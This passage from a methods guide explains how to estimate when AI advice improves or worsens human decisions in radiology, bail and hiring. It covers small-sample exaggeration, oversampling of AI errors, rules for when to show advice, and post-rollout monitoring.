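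In the chest X-ray data, the estimate for the rare stratum was much less precise. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, 176,130 readings gave a 95% interval about 0.4 points wide. When it was off by more than 80 points, 371 readings gave an interval about 15 points wide. The first group had 475 times as many readings, so if readings were independent and equally noisy in both groups, the rare group's interval would be about 22 times as wide. It was 40 times as wide, so each reading in the rare group was also less informative. Radiologists' errors may vary more when the AI is badly wrong, and the 371 readings may come from only a few patients. The estimated harm of 16.8 points was still large enough to distinguish from zero, but an estimate of 5 points would not have been.

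### What small studies find

A small study that finds a significant effect usually overstates it. With 20 decisions per arm where the AI is wrong, the standard error of the effect is about 14 points, so only an estimate of 27 points or more is significant. If the advice actually lowers accuracy by 15 points, every significant estimate is off by at least 12 points.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50% power. Below 10% power, significant estimates also often have the wrong sign. The table applies this method to cases where the AI is wrong and unassisted accuracy is 80%. The figures are approximate, especially for the smallest samples.

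| True fall in accuracy | AI-wrong decisions per arm | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 135 | 80% | 17 points | almost none |
| 15 points | 50 | 40% | 24 points | almost none |
| 15 points | 20 | 19% | 35 points | 0.6% |
| 3 points | 20 | 6% | 31 points | 25% |

The true effects in the last two rows differ by a factor of five, but the significant estimates are nearly the same size. A reader told only that a small study found a significant fall of about 30 points cannot tell whether the true effect is the larger or the smaller one. In the last row, a quarter of the significant results would suggest that wrong advice improves accuracy.

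Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared to be 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Other research on the sex ratio suggested a true difference of less than 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference by a factor of 8 on average.

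Exaggerated estimates also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. A researcher who assumed the 35-point fall was accurate would plan for about 26 decisions per arm where the AI is wrong, which gives only a 23% chance of detecting the true fall of 15 points. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend choosing the assumed effect from outside evidence and repeating the calculation for several plausible values. They also recommend doing this after a study is finished, to judge how far to trust a significant result.

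### Oversampling the AI's mistakes

If past cases have reference answers, the researcher can run the AI on them first and include a larger share of the cases it gets wrong than would occur naturally. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of an archive's scans, and its advice raises human accuracy from 85% to 89% when the AI is right but lowers it from 80% to 65% when the AI is wrong. The true average effect is then 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 15 = 3.05 percentage points. The table compares two trials with 1,000 decisions per arm, treating the decisions as independent.

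| | Representative sample | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| AI-right decisions per arm | 950 | 700 |
| AI-wrong decisions per arm | 50 | 300 |
| Standard error of the effect when the AI is right | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Standard error of the effect when the AI is wrong | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Expected average effect without reweighting | +3.05 | −1.7 |
| Expected average effect after reweighting | +3.05 | +3.05 |
| Standard error of the reweighted average | 1.5 | 1.7 |

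Oversampling raises the power to detect the harm from 40% to almost 99% and only slightly reduces the precision of the average. But the average over the oversampled decisions is negative because the AI is wrong in 30% of them, compared with 5% normally. To correct this, the researcher weights each AI-wrong decision by 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 and each AI-right decision by 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36.

This saves reading time, but someone still has to find the mistakes. At a 5% error rate, an archive needs about 6,000 scans to supply 300 different mistakes. If it contains only 50 mistakes, each must appear several times, and the small number of different mistakes again limits statistical power.

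Oversampling cases where the AI and the reference answer disagree also picks up errors in the reference answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reference answer is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the reference answer is wrong in about five in six disagreements. A panel that can't see the AI's output should therefore re-read the disagreements, along with a random sample of the other cases.

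Another method is to include more patients with the disease. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them malignant. This gives precise estimates of accuracy on both cancers and healthy patients, but the number of cases the AI gets wrong still depends on its error rate in each group.

#### When the researcher does not know which cases are wrong

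In a trial on new patients, nobody knows in advance which cases the AI will get wrong, but the researcher can oversample cases where the AI has low confidence. Suppose these make up 20% of cases, and the AI is wrong on 15% of them and on 2.5% of the rest. In a representative sample of 1,000 decisions per arm, the AI is wrong on 50. If 700 of the 1,000 are low-confidence cases instead, it is wrong on about 112.

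This makes the estimated effect over all AI-wrong cases less precise, raising its standard error from 8.8 to 9.8 points. Confident mistakes make up 40% of the AI's mistakes in practice, but the new sample contains only seven or eight per arm, so each gets a large weight. The sample is much better for estimating harm on low-confidence mistakes, where the standard error falls from 11.4 to 6.1 points. It is a poor choice if the main concern is that people will believe an AI that is confidently wrong.

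#### How a high error rate changes trust

Reweighting the results to match the natural mix of cases doesn't correct for how frequent AI errors change people's behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and less willing to rely on it later. Participants who see the AI fail on 30% of cases may follow it less than they would follow one that seldom errs, as in experiments with planted errors, and the trial would then understate the harm of a rare mistake.

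When the AI is rarely wrong, each person sees few of its mistakes, so one solution is to recruit more people. If each radiologist reads 60 scans, 30 of them with AI advice, and the advice is wrong 5% of the time, each sees an average of 1.5 wrong answers. Collecting 135 assisted decisions on scans the AI got wrong then takes 90 radiologists, compared with 15 at an error rate of 30%.

A partial solution is to oversample cases the AI gets wrong only in the unassisted arm, where nobody sees the AI's mistakes. In the example above, keeping 50 AI-wrong decisions in the assisted arm and raising the number in the unassisted arm to 300 lowers the standard error from 8.8 to 7.1 points. Because AI-wrong cases tend to be hard, people in the unassisted arm would see harder cases than usual, which could affect how carefully they read.

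Researchers can also measure how trust changes with the AI's error rate. They would randomly assign some people to a set of scans where the AI is wrong 5% of the time and others to a set where it is wrong 30% of the time. Both sets would include the same few scans that the AI gets wrong, and researchers would compare how often each group follows the AI on those scans.

### Pooling strata and studies

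Merging small strata gives a larger sample but changes what is estimated. An estimate for all scans the AI got wrong gives the average harm across its mistakes, which can hide a type of mistake that is much more damaging than the rest. Shrinkage is a compromise between merging the strata and estimating each one separately.

Researchers can also pool studies. For example, they could combine three small studies that estimate the effect of wrong advice on accuracy, weighting each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error.

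| Study | Estimated effect | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −18 | 10 | 34% |
| B | −8 | 9 | 42% |
| C | −17 | 12 | 24% |
| Pooled | −13.5 | 5.8 | 100% |

None of the three studies is significant alone, but the pooled 95% interval runs from about −25 to −2 points. This assumes that wrong advice has the same effect in every study. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, because the AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, the pooled standard error rises to 8.3 and the interval includes zero.

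If only significant results are published, pooling studies does not remove exaggeration, because the average of overstated estimates is also overstated. Studies therefore need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, whether or not those results are significant. Others could combine the results if each study gave the number of correct decisions in each arm and stratum, ideally with the number of different people and cases behind each count.

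### When a trial finds no harm

Sometimes nobody in a trial follows the AI into a mistake. The true rate may still be above zero. If each AI-wrong decision has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n independent decisions all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30. If people with advice make no mistakes on 60 AI-wrong cases, the upper limit on their error rate in such cases is 3/60, or 5%. The same limit applies to the rate of harm, because advice can only have harmed a decision that turned out wrong.

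The number n must count only decisions where the AI is wrong. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, a trial with 300 assisted decisions includes only about three that test what people do when it is wrong. If people make no mistakes in the trial, the exact formula with n = 3 gives an upper limit of 63% on how often they go wrong when the AI does, while using n = 300 would give about 1%. Showing that this rate is below 1% would take 300 cases where the AI is wrong, or 30,000 assisted decisions.

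Repeated readings of the same scans also weaken the bound. If the 60 correct decisions came from ten radiologists reading the same six scans, the trial tested only six of the AI's mistakes. If the readers always agreed, n would be 6 and the upper limit would be 39%.

The upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. For example, suppose two AI systems are tested, one in a trial with 300 decisions where the AI was wrong and the other in a trial with only 60, and nobody follows the wrong advice in either trial. A hospital that used the upper limits of 1% and 5% as expected rates would treat the second system as five times as harmful as the first, even though the trials differed only in the number of these decisions.

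The paper recommends combining the data with what is already known and keeping the full range of uncertainty. Suppose similar systems misled people in 10% of decisions where the AI was wrong, and the researcher counts that experience as 20 decisions, with people misled in two. If nobody is misled in 60 further decisions where the AI is wrong, the estimated rate is 2 / (20 + 60) = 2.5%. The weight of 20 is a judgement about how similar the systems are, so the researcher should also report the result for other weights.

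## Using the estimates to decide where the AI should assist

A radiologist will read the next scan either with the AI's advice or without it, however uncertain the estimates are. An assistance rule specifies in advance which kinds of cases get the advice, using only information available before the decision.

### The options for each kind of case

An organisation has four main options.

| Option | When it is best | Main drawback |
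|---|---|---|
| Show the advice from the start | It corrects more errors than it causes | People may follow wrong answers |
| Hide the advice | It causes more errors than it corrects, or changes too little to be worth reading | People lose the corrections |
| Show it after a first answer | People have useful knowledge of their own that early advice would crowd out | It takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer |
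| Let the AI decide alone | The AI is more accurate than people are with its help | Nobody catches its mistakes |

A trial that randomly shows or hides the advice compares the first two options. Recording the AI's advice even when it is hidden gives the accuracy of the AI alone on the same cases. Showing the advice after a first answer needs its own arm in the trial, because people who have committed to an answer may treat the advice differently.

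In the following invented example, the scans from the hospital where advice raises accuracy from 80% to 82% are sorted by the AI's stated confidence.

| AI's confidence | Share of scans | Accuracy, advice hidden | Accuracy, advice shown | Effect in points | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 70% | 83% | 87% | +4 | 97% |
| 70 to 90% | 20% | 74% | 74% | 0 | 80% |
| Under 70% | 10% | 71% | 63% | −8 | 61% |
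| All scans | 100% | 80% | 82% | +2 | 90% |

Showing the advice everywhere gains 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.0 points over never showing it. Hiding it only in the last band gains 2.8 points. The 0.8-point improvement depends only on the last band, since both rules show the advice in the other two. It is small despite the 8-point harm in that band because the band contains only 10% of cases. If the estimate of −8 has a standard error of 4, the improvement has a standard error of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.6 points.

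If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital should go much further and let the AI decide alone in the first two bands, where it is more accurate than assisted radiologists, while hiding its advice in the third. This would bring accuracy to 91%. But the law may require a physician's signature, and no one would catch the AI's mistakes in those two bands, on about 6% of all scans, before they affected patients. Radiologists who read only the hardest tenth of scans might also lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. A hospital that rejects this option should say which of these reasons it is relying on.

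### The rule

Let L be the cost of the error on a case, which is zero if the decision is right. For cases with features x, the rule is to show the advice when

E[L(hidden) − L(shown) | X = x] > c,

where c is the cost of showing it, in the same units. If all errors cost the same, the left side is the conditional effect on accuracy. In the middle band it is zero, so any cost at all is a reason to hide the advice there.

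The main resource that AI assistance uses is usually people's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's first judgment only by contradicting it, and that experts in high-stakes work lose time reconciling the two. Suppose each contradiction takes two minutes to resolve, and leads the expert to correct an error one time in ten and to abandon a right answer one time in twenty. Twenty contradictions then take 40 minutes and prevent one error on balance. If experts accepted the advice half as often, they would spend the same time but change half as many decisions, so preventing one error would take 80 minutes.

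Wolczynski and colleagues propose a system that takes the expert's first answer and confidence, estimates how likely the expert is to accept contrary advice, and withholds the advice when the expected benefit is too small. The system added more value than conventional designs in their tests, but those tests simulated the experts' responses.

The rule does not require a statistically significant effect. Requiring significance before any change favours the hospital's current practice, even when the best estimate suggests that a change would help. Shrinking each stratum's estimate before applying the rule is a better way to deal with noise.

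### Signals that exist before the decision

The ideal rule would hide the advice whenever the AI is wrong. In the hospital example, it would keep the 4-point gain on the 90% of scans that the AI gets right and avoid the harm on the rest, for an average gain of 3.6 points across all scans. Nobody can follow this rule, because the reference answer arrives too late. A practical rule has to use information available before the decision, such as the AI's confidence, the machine that took the scan, or disagreement between two AI systems.

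The substitute is imperfect because, in the example, the low-confidence band contains only 39% of the AI's mistakes, and the AI is right on most of the scans in it. Compared with showing the advice everywhere, hiding it in that band gains half of the 1.6 points that the ideal rule would gain.

In practice, confidence scores can be weak signals of whether an answer is right. In the oversight tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the scores to match the models' accuracy did not necessarily improve this separation. Rescaling can lower an overconfident 95% to a more accurate 80%, but a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one usually still does.

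### Unequal error costs

The accuracy figures for the three bands may hide different kinds of error. Suppose radiologists make the following errors per 100 scans in each band.

| AI's confidence | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 4 missed findings, 13 false alarms | 5 missed findings, 8 false alarms |
| 70 to 90% | 8 missed findings, 18 false alarms | 8 missed findings, 18 false alarms |
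| Under 70% | 12 missed findings, 17 false alarms | 8 missed findings, 29 false alarms |

An AI that flags anything suspicious when it is unsure could produce the last row. If all errors count equally, the advice helps in the first band and harms in the last, as before. If a missed finding counts ten times as much as a false alarm, showing the advice raises the weighted error total from 53 to 58 in the first band and lowers it from 137 to 109 in the last. The hospital should then show the advice only when the AI is unsure, which is the opposite of what it should do if all errors count equally.

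Showing the advice in the last band is worthwhile if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and showing it in the first band is worthwhile only if a miss is less than five times as bad. Between three and five, the best rule is to show the advice in every band. Hospital staff who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree on whether it is below three, between three and five, or above five.

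### Valuing a rule on data that did not produce it

An analyst can use an evenly randomised trial to estimate the value of a rule for when to show the AI's advice, even if nobody has yet used that rule. In about half of the cases, the random assignment will match the rule's choice to show or hide the advice. The accuracy of the decisions in those cases estimates the accuracy under the rule. If the trial gave some cases a higher chance of advice than others, the analyst must weight each matching case by one divided by its chance of matching.

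This works only if the analyst chose the rule using other data. Suppose advice has no effect in any of ten equal strata, and each estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points. About half of the estimates will be negative by chance. A rule that hides the advice in those strata will appear to beat showing it everywhere by 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 points on average, although the true improvement is zero. In the three-band example, an improvement of 0.8 points would deserve little trust if the analyst had tried several cut-offs for "low confidence" and kept the one that gave an estimate of −8 points.

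The three-band rule should be compared with the best single option for everyone, which it beats by 0.8 points. It gains 2.8 points over no advice, but most of that comes from having the AI at all.

A new trial could compare the rule with showing the advice on every scan. If decisions are independent, detecting an improvement from 82.0% to 82.8% with 80% power would take about 35,500 decisions per arm. But the two policies differ only on low-confidence scans. Detecting the 8-point difference there would take about 540 low-confidence scans per arm, which a hospital would find among about 5,400 scans of all kinds. The researcher should still check the other confidence bands, because hiding the advice on some cases may change how people treat it on the rest.

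### Learning when to provide the bail score

Researchers can use policy learning to search directly for the rule with the lowest estimated cost-weighted error among all rules of a certain form, instead of estimating effects stratum by stratum. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to do this when outcomes are missing, using the fact that the difference in this error between the arms doesn't depend on the unseen outcomes.

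A more flexible set of rules gives the search more ways to fit noise. In their analysis, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the rule found and the best rule in the set grows with the square root of v / n, where v measures the set's flexibility and n is the number of cases. A set four times as flexible needs four times as many cases for the same guarantee.

For the bail trial, the search covered rules based on the three risk scores, and each rule had to move in one direction as the scores rose. With new crimes as the outcome, the search selected a rule that provides the assessment only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime are both fairly high and the violence flag is raised. This rule lowered the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point compared with never providing the assessment. That figure appears to come from the same hearings used to choose the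 rule, which would make it optimistic.

They also searched for cases in which the judge should simply follow the recommendation. The trial can only bound the accuracy of the assessment alone, so they required an improvement even if every missing outcome counted against following the recommendation. The resulting rule again covered only the highest scores, and it improved the worst case by 0.4 points.

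### Selective recommendations in a hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested assistance rules by randomly assigning each of 1,083 participants one rule. Participants saw each applicant's role, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineers were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Role or personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

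| Rule | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |

The predictive rule gives the most accurate recommendation for each type. It recommends hiring type E applicants because at least half of them are good when engineers are counted. But participants already knew to hire engineers. Most of the other type E applicants are bad, so "reject" is more useful advice even though it is more often wrong.

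The table also separates the effect of withholding advice from the effect of changing it. Withholding advice on types B and C raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the advice on type E was "hire". When the advice on type E was "reject", withholding seemed to lower accuracy by 1.5 points, though this difference is within the noise. The two effects differ by 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. The effect of withholding advice on some types therefore seems to depend on the advice given on others. One reason is that "hire" covers four types under the predictive rule and three under the complementary rule, so the same word carries different information.

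If an experiment randomises several recommendation rules, a researcher could build a new rule by choosing the recommendation that worked best for each kind of case. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this gives the best possible combination if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. The hiring results give reason to doubt that condition, so the researcher should test the combined rule as a whole before relying on it.

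They also derive a rule for organisations that have records of unassisted decisions but have not run a trial of advice. The rule recommends an action only where enough of people's decisions to do the opposite were mistakes. If a bad hire does three times as much harm as a missed good one, the rule recommends hiring a type of applicant when at least 75% of those whom people rejected would have been good. It recommends rejection when at least 25% of those whom people hired were bad. If a type meets both conditions, the rule picks the recommendation with the larger expected gain. The method assumes that people are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right. It also requires data on how rejected applicants would have performed, which organisations usually lack because they see outcomes only for the people they hired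 (the selective labels problem).

### AI, radiologist or both

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues can be used to compare the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used readings by the 159 radiologists in the separate-cases design. They trained a neural network on 259 X-rays to predict the result of each option, then tested it on the other 65 by choosing the option with the best predicted result for each X-ray. The score was 1 minus the probability error, minus a penalty whenever a radiologist took part.

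| Charge for a radiologist | Best single option for all cases | Radiologist's share of airspace opacity cases | Radiologist's share of heart and central chest cases | Gain over best single option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radiologist with AI | 94% | 79% | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | Radiologist with AI | 54% | 2% | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | AI alone | 8% | 0% | 0.010 |
| 0.10 or 0.20 | AI alone | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Choosing case by case helped when the penalty for using radiologists' time was zero or small. Once the penalty reached 0.10, the network sent every case to the AI.

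A simple rule may achieve much of the gain without a neural network. On the test X-rays, the AI alone scored higher than radiologists using the AI for abnormalities of the heart and central chest (0.768 against 0.743), but lower for airspace opacity, or cloudy areas in the lungs (0.697 against 0.771). A rule that left heart and central chest findings to the AI and airspace opacity to radiologists using the AI would have gained 0.012 at a charge of 0.05, slightly more than the network. At a charge of 0.02, it would have achieved about four-fifths of the network's gain. These figures overstate the rule's benefit, because the rule was chosen after seeing the test results. Still, Gao and colleagues compare their network only with using a single option for both kinds of finding, so the comparison does not show how much choosing case by case within each kind adds. With 65 X-rays in the test, differences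 of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A related rule lets the AI decide when it is confident and passes the other cases to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 AI-written sentences that raters had to check for factual accuracy. Their AI checker answered each item 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did much the same with 1,586 questions on subjects from long documents to deception.

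| Accuracy | Fact-checking | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI alone, its low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People alone, the same items | 71.3% | 28.4% |

Low confidence is a reason to hand over a case only if people do better on it than the AI. In the fact-checking task, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 15% of sentences passed to them, which raised overall accuracy by 0.15 × 10.8 = 1.6 points. On the mixed questions, people did worse than the AI even where its confidence was low, and the gain was only 0.4 points. Some of the difference could be because Jain and colleagues chose their confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to report accuracy, while Xu and colleagues chose theirs on 40% of the questions and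 reported results on the rest.

Shi and colleagues made the largest search for such rules. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, method of rescaling that signal, and pairing of people with a model. In each, they tried rules such as using the person's or the model's answer, depending on which was more confident. On average, even the rule that did best on the test data was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the people or the model alone. Because they picked that rule after seeing the test results, a rule chosen beforehand would probably have done worse.

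Sonnet was wrong and the unassisted committee right on 12.7% of items, so a perfect choice between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The rules could not identify those items, especially when the model was confidently wrong. Assisting people did not help the rules either. People who worked with subtask delegation reported higher confidence, so the rule picked their answers more often, and the combined accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unassisted people (95% interval −1.7 to 0.6).

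Changing what people see may work better. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of display on the low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's verdict along with its reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did not appear to lower accuracy.

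Combining the AI's confident answers with majority votes from people who had this evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people were unassisted. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the ratings came from different waves of the study and people from earlier waves could take part in the later one.

### The case for the same treatment everywhere

The measured gains from selective rules are mostly a point or two, and sometimes nothing. An organisation has to weigh them against the work of maintaining the rule, explaining it and checking that the software applies it. People also have to understand the rule. In the hiring experiment, 376 of the 961 participants who had an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong, although the screen displayed the rule beside every decision. The benefits of the better designs were clearer among those who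 answered correctly.

A rule that helps patients overall can still be unfair to some of them. Suppose the −8 points in the low-confidence band is an average of −12 for three-quarters of the patients and +4 for the rest. Hiding the advice from everyone in the band would reduce errors overall but increase them in the smaller group. Showing it to everyone isn't automatically fair either, since that would harm the larger group. A rule that also takes group into account might fix this, but the estimate for a small group is noisy, and a hospital may have legal or ethical reasons not to treat patients differently by, say, sex or ethnicity. The hospital should at least estimate the rule's effect in each group before adopting it.

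The strongest practical objection is that people draw conclusions from the absence of advice. A trial hides advice at random, so its absence carries no information, but under a rule that hides low-confidence advice, its absence means that the AI had low confidence in the case. Some radiologists would then look more carefully, while others might dangerously take a blank screen to mean that the AI found nothing. The trial's estimate for "advice hidden" therefore no longer applies under the rule. A label such as "advice withheld: low confidence" would prevent radiologists from misreading the blank screen, but the label is itself a kind of advice and needs testing.

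Withholding advice in some cases can also change how people respond to it in the others. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it. This added reliance helps if the remaining advice is good, but does harm when the AI is confidently wrong.

For the hospital in the example, an improvement of 0.8 points with an interval that nearly reaches zero is a weak reason to give up uniform provision. The reason would be much stronger if the same band held 30% of the scans, or if errors on scans in that band were unusually serious.

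### How estimates expire

How people respond to an AI's advice can change after a trial ends. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs), using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged in its first year of use, but only 12% by the second. When the AI found no embolism, they disagreed on only 2 to 3% of scans throughout.

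An estimate from the first year would therefore describe behavior that has since changed. If people simply follow all advice more often, the gains and losses grow together, and the best rule may stay the same while its value changes. If they learn which advice to trust, the harm in some bands may disappear. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether their radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it. A panel could find out by reviewing a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output. The rejection rate would fall mainly for correct flags if the radiologists had learned, and for false flags too if they had stopped checking.

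Patient deaths were roughly unchanged after the introduction, but they are an insensitive measure here. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-point fall in rejections affected the diagnosis on only about 2% of all scans. The software's interface also improved during the period, which may have contributed to the fall. The trend also varied among radiologists. At the 95th percentile of disagreement, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then returned to about 50% by the fifth.

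When Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of the fact-checking study with the same pool of raters, the raters' unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations, which had helped earlier, no longer significantly improved accuracy on low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence, which had made no significant difference overall in the earlier wave, now significantly lowered accuracy. As people improve, they make fewer errors for the advice to correct and give more right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so the break-even accuracy rises even if the AI stays the same.

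A new version of the AI can invalidate a rule as soon as it is installed. A stated confidence of 70% may mean something different in the new version, so the same scan can fall in a different confidence band. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on recent scans without showing clinicians the output. Where the versions give the same answer in the same confidence band, the old estimates are a reasonable starting point. If they differ on 6% of scans, new randomised evidence is most urgent for that 6%. Announcing a "better" version could still change how much people trust the AI on all scans, including those where the versions agree.

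### Rollout, monitoring and stopping

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad rule and can measure the rule's effect. The hospital first runs the AI without showing its advice, then shows the advice to a few volunteers on a random share of cases, then extends it site by site. The order of the sites should be random. In the embolism rollout, the three largest sites, which performed 75% of the scans, received the AI first, so a simple comparison of early and late sites would partly compare large hospitals with small ones.

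After the rollout, the hospital can keep hiding the advice on a small random sample of the cases where it would normally appear. Suppose the invented hospital reads 50,000 scans a year, of which 35,000 fall in the high-confidence band. Hiding the advice on 5% of those gives 1,750 unassisted readings. If the hospital obtains reference answers for these and for as many assisted ones, the yearly estimate of the effect will have a standard error of about 1.2 points. This is enough to distinguish a gain of 4 points from none, but not from a gain of 2. Hiding the advice would also lead to about 70 extra errors a year, so the hospital needs to justify the sample and review its size. To reduce the harm, it could use fewer scans or have a second radiologist check the unassisted readings after they are recorded.

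The hospital should also show the advice in a sample of cases from the bands where the rule hides it. Otherwise, the hospital would never discover that a new version of the AI or more experienced staff had made the advice useful there. Because the last estimate suggested harm, this sample should be smaller, and each case in it should have a second reader.

The hospital can track some warning signs weekly without reference answers, such as how often people reject the AI's answer in each band, how long they take, and what share of cases falls into each band. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to bring forward the next review. For example, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would justify an earlier review, even though it may turn out to be an improvement.

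The hospital should write down its stopping criteria before the rollout. For example, it might hide the advice in a band when the 95% interval for its effect lies wholly below zero, and begin an urgent review when the best estimate falls below −3 points. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital tests the accumulating data ten times at even intervals, each time at the 5% level, it has a 19% chance of at least one significant result when the advice has no effect. Statistical methods for sequential trials correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check. A hospital may prefer to accept more false alarms for harm, because pausing the advice for a month usually does less damage than missing a real problem. It may then apply the stricter standard when it decides whether to extend the advice to a new band.

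Stopping also requires people who can work without the AI. If years of assistance have weakened their judgment, switching the AI off will not restore the hospital's earlier accuracy. The hospital can also use the retained sample to detect this decline early, by checking whether unassisted accuracy falls on scans of similar difficulty.
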